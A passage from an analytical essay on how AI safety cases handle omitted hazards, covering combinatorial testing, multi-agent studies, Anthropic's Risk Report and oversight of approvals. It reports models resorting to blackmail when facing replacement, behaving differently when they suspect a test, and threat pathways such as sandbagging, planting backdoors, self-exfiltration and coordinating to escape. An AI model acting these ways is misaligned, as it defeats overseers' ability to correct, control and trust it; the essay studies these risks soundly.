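So a tester who tried one condition at a time would probably have missed about a third of the NASA failures and most of the browser failures. But the same data suggest that serious failures don't usually need an elaborate combination. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, a zero in one database field was enough to crash the network of the USS Yorktown and disable the ship.

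If failures need few conditions, testers can cover the relevant combinations with few tests, because each test covers many pairs at once. With 20 conditions that are each present or absent, eight well-chosen tests cover all four present/absent combinations of every pair. Setting up each condition and each pair separately takes 211 tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends testing all combinations of four to six values. Covering all combinations of six conditions at a time takes at least 64 tests, and in practice several times as many.

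These counts include only failures that somebody found and could explain. Of 342 medical device recalls, only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions, and the unexplained ones may have been more complicated. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose variables take few values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. When testers tried all pairs of inputs on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, they found more than 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface.

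A coding agent is outside those limits. It works through long sequences of steps, and its input is free text, so even the number of conditions depends on how an analyst describes them. An analyst could count a rushed request on a Friday evening as one condition or three.

### The rule on triple faults in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sets a default limit on the combinations of faults that car makers need to consider. Its part on hardware (ISO, 2018) treats faults that can cause danger only in combination with at least two others as "safe faults unless shown to be relevant in the technical safety concept", which is the design's account of its safety requirements and mechanisms.

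Suppose two independent safety mechanisms would each catch a fault in a steering controller. The car is in danger only if the controller and both mechanisms fail, so engineers may classify the controller's fault as safe and leave it out of the calculations. ISO advises them to consider at least the pairs of faults that follow from the design, such as a fault in a component together with a fault in the mechanism that guards it, but they don't have to study every pair.

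Engineers can look beyond pairs of faults when a design gives them reason to, and ISO mentions redundant safety mechanisms as an example. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) followed the default and went no further than pairs, partly to keep the number of cases manageable. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), by another team, also analysed some triple faults.

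The default relies on faults being independent. If three independent faults each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, all three coincide 1 time in a billion. If a power surge that disables all three has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the combined failure is about 10,000 times as likely. The vocabulary of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) distinguishes such common cause failures from cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. Where a design needs independence, engineers must provide evidence for it. But analysts tend to believe that events are independent when observation would show a correlation, according to In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*.

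*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes ISO 26262 for having no explicit requirement to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards affect each other, or to add up the risk from the whole vehicle. It also criticizes the standard for assuming that a vehicle is safe if it works as designed.

The payments company can't apply the triple-fault rule to its agent. The rule covers random hardware faults, which are rare and have failure rates that engineers can look up, but an agent can weaken a test without any part failing. Combinations of three conditions can also be frequent. At 200 changes a day, three independent conditions that are each present in a tenth of changes would coincide about once every five days.

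### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly run several AI agents together, though they mostly test models one at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's good behaviour carries over to a team. Either a single agent or a team of nine, all using the same model, built a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

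With Claude Mythos Preview, one of five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

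The effect of working in a team therefore depended on both the model and the task. A developer who had tested Mythos Preview only on the news task might have concluded that teamwork hardly mattered and left it out of the safety case.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work, tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they saw one. Accounting for these behaviours removed 84% of the estimated gap. The explanation worked less well on the news task. An AI model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

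Two safeguards also had overlapping effects. Putting one agent in charge of safety raised the sepsis score by about 26 points over an ordinary team, and a written safety specification raised it by about 15. Using both raised it by about 32 points, so a safety case that added the separate gains to get 41 would have overstated their combined benefit. The pair was still the most reliable of the remedies, while mutual review and a group chat did not reliably help.

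### A clinic with scattered facts

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) crossed two factors in a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook anyone they displaced. The first factor was whether one coordinator handled every caller or each caller had a separate agent. The second was whether the facts that made a case urgent came in one call or were spread over two to five.

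The table shows how far the success rate fell, in percentage points, compared with a coordinator that received all the facts in one call.

| Model | Separate agents only | Scattered facts only | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 29.1 | 32.6 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | −1.3 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
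| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 15.8 | 25.4 | 24.2 |

For GPT-5.6-sol, each factor looks minor alone, and a developer with a cut-off of five points would leave both out of the safety case. Together they lower the score by almost 40 points. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, the combined effect is roughly the sum of the two separate effects, so testing each factor separately would have predicted the result quite well.

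Three models out of five can't be taken as an estimate of how common interactions are, because Paliskara and colleagues built the scattered condition to test how well agents share information, which is where a team is most likely to struggle. The harm is also a missed appointment in a simulation rather than a catastrophe. Still, the same pair of factors interacted strongly in some models and hardly at all in others, so a company that changes the model behind its agents can't assume that an old result about a pair still holds.

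When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish booking before ending a call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. This was higher than the 84.3% its coordinator achieved without those instructions.

### The same choices with different results

Some effects don't appear in any single agent's behaviour. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition the number was the same for all nine members of a group, and in another it differed between them. Across all the groups, both conditions used the same set of prompts.

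The agents made nearly the same choices overall, whether their group shared a number or had different ones. Those running on the model Sol requested option A 160 times out of 216 with a shared number and 158 times with different numbers. But 9 of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, and none of the groups with a shared number did. A tester who looked at the agents one by one would have found almost no difference between the conditions.

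Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found something similar in traffic. They gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip, then added a one-sentence warning that others might follow it. Most agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without all settling on one road. A warning like this could look harmless, or even sensible, in a test of one agent, so Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations.

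### When either factor is enough

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment showed a different pattern. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and checked whether they would act against the company. They varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's new direction and whether the model faced replacement. A chart reproduced in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) marks possible problems in three of the four combinations, all but the one with neither factor. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), likewise reports that either factor could be enough to cause misbehavior and that the models behaved ethically when both were absent.

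Testing one factor at a time from a clean baseline would have found both of these factors. But an analyst who started with both present and removed only one might find that the model misbehaved about as often as before, and might conclude that the removed factor didn't matter. Testing the other factor the same way would lead to the same conclusion. A safety case based on these results would leave out both causes of the misbehaviour.

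The experiments held other conditions fixed, including the model's freedom to act alone and its lack of ethical ways to reach its goal. They show what can happen under those conditions, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

### The test as one of the conditions

All these laboratory results come from tests, which matters if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. But the gap is large enough that a safety case can't assume the test setting has no effect.

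In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This may not have changed how the model behaved, but the tests contain few cases where it didn't consider the possibility, so there is little to compare against.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful behaviour. If all of them represent real use, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them and behaved differently as a result, only the other 40 are informative, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even the 7% limit assumes that those 40 tests are typical of real use and that the model always writes down its suspicions.

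A model's suspicion that it is being tested can hide the effect of any other factor. If a model misuses a password only when it believes that nobody is checking, giving it a password in a test will seem to make no difference. Adding more factors to the test doesn't help, because the model's suspicion stays the same throughout.

Researchers can try to vary how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model's misbehaviour rose somewhat. Developers can also compare test results with records of real use, but this may not get easier. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in operation and investigate after an incident.

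### What rate of interaction is too high

Whether separate screening is a fair default depends on how much harm an interaction could do as well as how common interactions are. For pairs, a rough limit is:

highest acceptable rate of harmful pairs = tolerated risk / (number of pairs × risk added by one harmful pair)

Suppose the payments company wants to leave out thirty factors that showed no separate effect. They form 435 pairs. The company tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of a long outage in six months. A pair as harmful as weakened tests with skimming reviewers would cause about two long outages on average in that time, so the chance of at least one is about 84%. The highest acceptable rate of harmful pairs is then 0.01 / (435 × 0.84), or about 1 in 37,000, and this would use up all the outage risk the company tolerates.

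In the factorial experiments, the rate of active interactions between two factors that didn't matter separately was about 180 times higher. Most active interactions are probably far less harmful, but the company has no data on what share would be as harmful.

If a harmful pair adds only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a long outage over the six months, the company can accept up to about 1 such pair in every 43. The 1 in 200 rate is well below that limit, so screening the factors separately would be reasonable, provided the company averaged over the other factors when testing each one, rather than starting from a clean baseline.

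To show by sampling that fewer than 1 pair in 37,000 is harmful, the company would need to test about 110,000 pairs and find no harmful ones. Its 30 conditions form only 435 pairs, so it makes more sense to test them all. The eight settings that cover every pair of 20 conditions can also cover every pair of 30. Ten trials in each setting, 80 in all, would give a 99.9% chance of exposing any particular pair that is as harmful as weakened tests combined with skimming reviewers, unless another condition in the same setting masked the effect. The trials could still miss milder pairs and failures that need three or more conditions.

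These limits apply only to accidents. An attacker has to find only one harmful pair, which would take at most 435 attempts if each harmful pair worked every time. Srinivasan and colleagues cite experiments in which adversaries combined individually safe AI models to carry out harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably alone. If the company's safety case covers deliberate attacks, a low rate of harmful pairs is therefore not enough to justify leaving factors out.

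## Whether the pathways nobody listed can be argued to be small

Testing every pair of listed conditions around a coding agent reveals nothing about a condition that nobody listed. A developer can deal with unlisted conditions by asserting that the list is complete. Anthropic was more explicit in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), where it gave the harm from unlisted pathways a separate term in its reasoning and argued that this term is low.

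### A sum with three terms

Anthropic assessed the risk as of 15 July 2026, mainly from two models: Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one, Model 2, which it uses only internally. It starts from all the catastrophic harm it should expect from misalignment in these models, after subtracting whatever its safeguards would prevent. It then divides that harm into three parts:

expected harm = harm through eight listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from engineered misalignment

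Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI puts it there on purpose, for example by slipping material into the training data. The listed and unlisted terms cover only misalignment that nobody intended. In the eight listed pathways, a model could:

1. hold back effort across safety research in general;
2. undermine particular pieces of safety research;
3. hide backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use;
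4. poison the training data of future models;
5. copy itself out of Anthropic's systems and operate independently;
6. keep running inside Anthropic without permission;
7. undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers;
8. undermine decisions in major governments.

Every possible harm from misalignment falls into exactly one of the three terms, so the equation is true by definition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the equation but doubts it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure the terms. The equation does at least keep readers from treating the unlisted term as zero.

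Anthropic divides the listed term into misalignment it already knows about and two kinds it might have missed, one that shows up across many kinds of input and one only in particular contexts. For each kind, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm the safeguards would not prevent. Claims 1 to 6 are mostly arguments that one of these factors is small, and they fill about 36 pages. Claim 7, on unlisted pathways, takes about two pages, and Claim 8, on engineered misalignment, less than one.

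### Claims 7 and 8

Claim 7 reads "Threat modeling is sufficient". The argument is roughly that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. For each pathway, it argues that the harm is unlikely or that its staff would notice and stop it.

Claim 8 reads "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". Anthropic argues that it would be hard to build a capable hidden behaviour into a model without the company detecting it, and that anyone able to do so would probably not want a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore considers it "reasonable to confine our analysis to naturally-emerging misalignment".

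That is ordinary screening out, and a reviewer can challenge the reasons given for it. Mowshowitz disputes the reason about motives, because somebody could introduce a flaw for a modest purpose and cause something much worse. For instance, a supplier might plant training data that makes a model trust the supplier's own security product, and the model might then ignore real warnings from other products.

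Claim 7 is harder both to attack and to support. An analyst who screens out tsunamis at an inland plant can cite a fact about tsunamis, but no one can cite a fact about a pathway they haven't thought of. The evidence for Claim 7 therefore has to be about the search for pathways.

Anthropic's ratings make the two short claims more important than their length suggests. Based on the other claims, Anthropic considers the harm through the eight pathways very low, but it raised the rating to low because of uncertainty after recent incidents. It rates the engineered term as low. Mowshowitz notes that Claim 8 alone keeps the total from falling below low, since a sum can't be smaller than one of its terms. If "low" means the same thing throughout, most of the expected harm could lie in the parts covered in three pages. Mowshowitz doubts that the words have strict definitions, so this is hard to argue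 firmly.

### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

The report covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deals with job losses elsewhere. It doesn't treat cyberattacks as a main threat in their own right, which Mowshowitz finds odd even though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough.

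The misalignment section covers only current models, although it counts the ways a current model could make a future one misaligned. It also excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic's explicit exclusion is an improvement on Google DeepMind's Gemini case, because Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether that case covered plain mistakes. But the exclusion leaves harm from a careless model outside all three terms, and Claim 7 gives no assurance about it. Mowshowitz thinks this matters in practice, because most of what he saw in the failures that led up to OpenAI's Hugging Face breach was incidental harm.

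### From nine pathways to eight

Anthropic's list of pathways has changed little since its first attempt, the 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. There, Anthropic focused on pathways within Anthropic itself or a major government, where it thought its models would have the most power. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced nine "representative" pathways.

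By February 2026 Anthropic listed eight pathways, including the sabotage of research at other AI developers. It still called the threat "Sabotage" and followed the eight with a section called "Other pathways". Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 from the same month used the same eight and covered other pathways in about a page. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April for Claude Mythos Preview, widened the threat from actions that lead to "catastrophic" outcomes to those that lead to "significantly harmful" ones. In August Anthropic changed the threat to "misalignment in high-stakes settings", kept the eight pathways, and made the assessment of other pathways Claim 7.

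The list held steady for six months while the models became much more capable. That could mean it was nearly complete, or that nobody was trying hard to add to it.

Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, proposed a different kind of addition in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, which concerns models that finish training with mostly good aims and acquire dangerous ones during use. Redwood considers this the most plausible way for models to become consistently hostile in the near future, and thought that among existing risk reports only the one on Mythos dealt with it reasonably well. The proposal concerns how misalignment arises rather than what a misaligned model then does, so it doesn't add a ninth pathway, but it could require a developer to raise its estimate for each of the existing eight.

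### What an unsuccessful search is worth

As with the payments company's search for weakened tests, a search that finds no further pathway is only as informative as its chance of finding one that exists. Suppose a developer starts with a 30% chance that its list lacks an important pathway. Its experts search again and find nothing. If a search like this finds a missing pathway 40% of the time, the chance that one is still missing is:

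(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = about 0.20

The search reduced the chance of a missing pathway from 30% to 20%. If the search had been 95% likely to find a missing pathway, the chance would have dropped to about 2%. The experts may have been equally careful in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a description of their care which figure applies.

A developer could measure the detection rate. It might give a team the design documents of an older system whose failures are known inside the company but not to the team, and count how many of those failures the team lists. The result would be rough, since future AI systems differ from old ones, but the developer would have a measured estimate instead of an impression of thoroughness.

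Another argument is that if the eight pathways are typical of all the ways misalignment could do harm, and the safeguards work on those eight, the safeguards probably work on the rest too. Mowshowitz objects that this holds only if Anthropic had not thought about those particular risks when it designed its defences. Machine learning researchers test a model on data they kept out of its training for the same reason. Anthropic's staff knew the eight pathways and built safeguards with them in mind, so the safeguards probably work better on those eight than on others.

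Even if a list of pathways is nearly complete, most of the risk that remains after safeguards can come from pathways outside it. Suppose the eight listed pathways would account for 90% of the harm if there were no safeguards. The safeguards, designed for those pathways, prevent 95% of the harm on them but only half of the harm on the others. The listed pathways then contribute 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5% of the original harm, and the unlisted ones 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. As the safeguards for the listed pathways improve, the unlisted pathways will account for a larger share of the remaining harm.

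### Two teams and the overlap between their lists

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they have failed to see. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If half the second batch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many faults two inspectors both missed.

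For risk pathways, two teams would make lists without seeing each other's work:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

If one team lists 20 pathways, the other lists 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different pathways between them, so about 5 are missing. If only 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total rises to 60. The teams have then found 30 different pathways, so about 30 are missing.

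The formula assumes that every pathway is equally easy to find and that one team's success doesn't make the other's more likely. Both assumptions are doubtful here, and the way they fail makes the formula underestimate how many pathways were missed. Suppose there are 60 pathways, of which 20 are obvious and 40 obscure, and each team finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. On average each team lists 22, with between 16 and 17 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 29. The teams have found about 27 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had missed about 33.

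A large overlap between the lists of two similar teams is therefore only weak evidence that the lists are complete. If the overlap is small, there is strong evidence that many pathways are missing. Teams with different training would make the comparison more informative. AI safety researchers tend to read the same papers, so a developer might ask a fraud investigator or an engineer who runs data centres to write the second list. The formula also counts every pathway equally, though one missed pathway could matter more than all the rest.

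The second team has to write its list before it reads the first. This rules out most external reviews, because the reviewer starts with the developer's document. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find weak arguments, but it can't serve as a second list. Barrett and colleagues wanted reviewers to draw up their own pathways for the same reason.

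An outsider's search can also provide evidence about how large the unlisted pathways are. Mowshowitz describes a METR staff member who looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several that Anthropic had not known about, none as severe as those it already knew. This suggests that Anthropic's own list, though incomplete, contained the worst weaknesses. One search can't establish that pattern, but if several outsiders in a row found only minor new weaknesses, that would give some support to the claim that the remaining ones are small.

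Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). After 24 minutes, the model called the section candid and largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". This kind of check can expose things a company knows but doesn't publish, but Claim 7 is about things the company doesn't know. A model assessing the risk from models like itself is also hardly an independent reviewer.

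### Evaluations with an unexpected internet connection

Two omissions that came to light in 2026 show how such gaps can arise. In one, Anthropic wrongly assumed that its models had no internet access during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problem to a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside company had built. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so safety depended heavily on the environment being closed.

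Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a review of old transcripts that the company began after events at OpenAI. Staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed a model could have reached the internet, and reported three security incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, they noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts in which a model had internet access, and found a fourth incident, from January.

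They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had an AI model review the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is much better evidence than the first scan, but weaker than agreement between two independent searches. The staff already knew about the four incidents when they designed the wider search, so it was likely to find them again. Both stages would have missed an incident that left none of the signs. Anthropic could test for this by planting altered transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

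In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that the closed environments in which it trains and tests models might have configuration errors. But a developer can know this without knowing that a particular environment is open.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The other omission concerned classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

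The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the flagged traffic never reached any review process. Anyone who searched the usual logs would have found no sign that the safeguard was missing.

Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. It ran another model over everything people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic staff and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

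The gap already existed when Anthropic wrote its February report, in which the company "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its February rating from very low to low. It also concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely.

That last inference is correct, and it applies to Claim 7 as well. The classifier gap doesn't refute Claim 7, because it concerned biological weapons and not misalignment. But many of the same people presumably worked on both parts of the report, with many of the same habits, and a company that has just found one gap it didn't suspect should expect others. The transcripts show that this gap led to little harm, but they don't show how many other gaps there are.

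Both omissions involved familiar worries, models that reach outside systems and attackers who want biological weapons. In each case, Anthropic had missed a place where a safeguard wasn't working. Better threat modelling might therefore not have found either gap, since a team could list every pathway and still assume that a filter runs everywhere.

A more helpful list would cover every place where a developer's models run, including contractors' platforms and partners' test environments, and the safeguards the developer expects in each. Staff could then test each entry. They would send a harmless message that the filter should block, check that the filter blocks it and that the log records it, and try to open an outside connection from every environment that is supposed to have none. The developer could automate these checks and run them daily.

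### Incidents as a test of the list

A developer can also check its list against what has gone wrong. People who did not write the list take every incident and near miss from the past year, across several companies, and try to assign each to a listed pathway. If many don't fit, the list is poor. The pathways need clear definitions in advance, because almost any incident will fit a broad enough category.

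Good and Turing, whose wartime work led to the measure of weight of evidence, also found a way to estimate how much of a population is still unseen:

chance that the next incident is of a new type = types seen exactly once / number of incidents

Suppose the payments company has recorded 40 incidents and near misses with its coding agent and sorted them into types. If four types have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 4 in 40, or 10%. Types seen once were new very recently, so they indicate how often new types are still turning up. If every type had occurred several times, the estimate would be close to zero.

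For a safety case, this has an advantage over comparing two lists, because it estimates the share of future incidents that would fall outside the known types, not just the number of pathways. But it counts only detected incidents, so the classifier gap would have added nothing to the count for eleven months. The formula also gives every incident equal weight, so it is of little use for a pathway that accounts for one in a thousand incidents but nearly all the harm. There is no record of catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so a developer has to hope that near misses resemble them.

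### Limited capability as an argument about the unlisted

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October 2026, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report they reviewed "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

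Their reasons apply to unlisted pathways as well as the eight listed ones. If Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk on the pathways it studied, they are even less likely to reveal one on a pathway it never considered. But the argument from limited capability, like any inability argument, doesn't depend on which pathways were listed. Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is similar, and it probably supports a low estimate for unlisted pathways more strongly than Claim 7 does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

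Anthropic described a limit of this argument in its pilot report, where the evidence gave strong reassurance about pathways that need long, reliable execution and evasion of detection, but less about harm from one-off actions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

METR has not always accepted Anthropic's arguments. Its reviewers generally thought Anthropic had represented the evidence clearly in the Opus 4.6 report, though METR (2026) wanted more analysis in places. METR (2026) also found in its original review of the February report that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. A reviewer who agrees that the risk is low but rejects part of the argument is giving a second expert opinion, which a developer shouldn't cite as confirmation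 of its threat modelling.

Limited capability is also likely to become less reassuring as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

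A developer can limit the damage that any one-off action could do. If the payments company's agent can't reach the backups, no single command from it can destroy both the database and the means of restoring it, including a command that nobody thought to list. The company still has to check that the agent can't reach the backups by some other route, but it can test this because the claim is about its own systems.

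## Who may approve an omission, and when it stops being valid

Whoever writes a safety case benefits from leaving out a hazard factor, because the omission saves weeks of testing and lets the team have its release or training run sooner. Someone else should therefore approve the omission, and that approval should lapse when the reason for it no longer holds.

At the payments company, the head of payments engineering accepts the doubt about weakened library tests. She is responsible for outages, so she has a reason to be careful, but her engineers benefit from the agent. The manager who deals with angry shopkeepers after an outage gains less from the agent, but may not understand the argument about the tests. Any choice of approver involves this trade-off between knowledge and independence.

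### Dissent and vetoes inside a company

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for approval inside a company. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

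Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a safety case in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. The safety case covers alignment training, the sandbox that contains the model, and live monitoring. Another team member then looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Next the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI is still putting these rules into practice.

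The independent estimate could be especially useful for finding omissions. If the training team puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the dissenter puts it at 1 in 500, one of them may be counting something that the other left out. It would help even more if the dissenter listed the risk pathways before reading the case. A dissenter who reports to the manager in charge of the run also needs some protection, because a good dissent could delay that manager's project.

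*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the company's first safety framework, uses the space shuttle Challenger to argue for vetoes. Engineers could advise against the 1986 launch but could not block it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. The post recommends requiring approval from each of four groups before a risky release, and letting any of them halt work in an emergency.

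Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing an unjustified omission, independently of the others. If any one reviewer can veto the run, they will stop it 7 times out of 8, compared with half the time under a majority vote. But vetoes also block more sound cases. If each reviewer objects to 10% of sound cases, single vetoes stop 27% of them, compared with about 3% under a majority vote.

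The real advantage is probably smaller, because reviewers who read the same document tend to miss the same things. A company may also prefer to give a veto to someone unlikely to use it. No reviewer can veto an omission that neither the case nor the dissenting report mentions.

Company staff can make many such decisions before any outsider hears of them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, lists several that employees made around the Hugging Face breach: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they discovered that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. The campaign argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must ultimately answer for these decisions, because state attorneys general had secured commitments about such decisions.

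### What outsiders can add

Outside reviewers have less to gain from a release, but they usually know less about the system. Barrett and colleagues, who had little contact with Google DeepMind, could not tell whether some omissions in the Gemini case were deliberate. METR saw far more private material from Anthropic for its reviews. Neither group had the power to stop a release.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, or that a company will act if they disagree about the model's safety.

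The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of safety evidence before release, powers to halt a deployment and independent verification of safety claims. Another gap, which may matter most for omissions, is that nobody has officially defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. A government can't examine every pathway that a developer drops, but it can set the level of risk below which a developer may drop one, as nuclear regulators do. The company's approver would then decide only whether an omission meets the limit, not how much risk other people should bear.

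### Testing whether the approver understands

An approver can sign a case without understanding what it leaves out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which they claim to understand the case well enough to decide, give evidence for this, and record what they don't understand. A small team tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini-based agent to write the robots' code.

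In one exercise, the decision-maker notes which claims the safety case could omit without changing the decision. At the payments company, the head of engineering might list the claim that reviewers catch bad changes, because engineers can undo any change within ten minutes. She might also list the claim that engineers can undo changes, because reviewers will catch the bad ones. Each answer may be right by itself, but the company can't remove both claims. The decision-maker should therefore also note which claims the case could omit together.

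Another exercise is to describe a situation in which the decision was right according to the case as written but would have been wrong if the case had covered more harms. The head of engineering might describe an agent that never causes an outage but charges some customers twice for months. If she can't think of one, she probably hasn't considered what the scope excludes.

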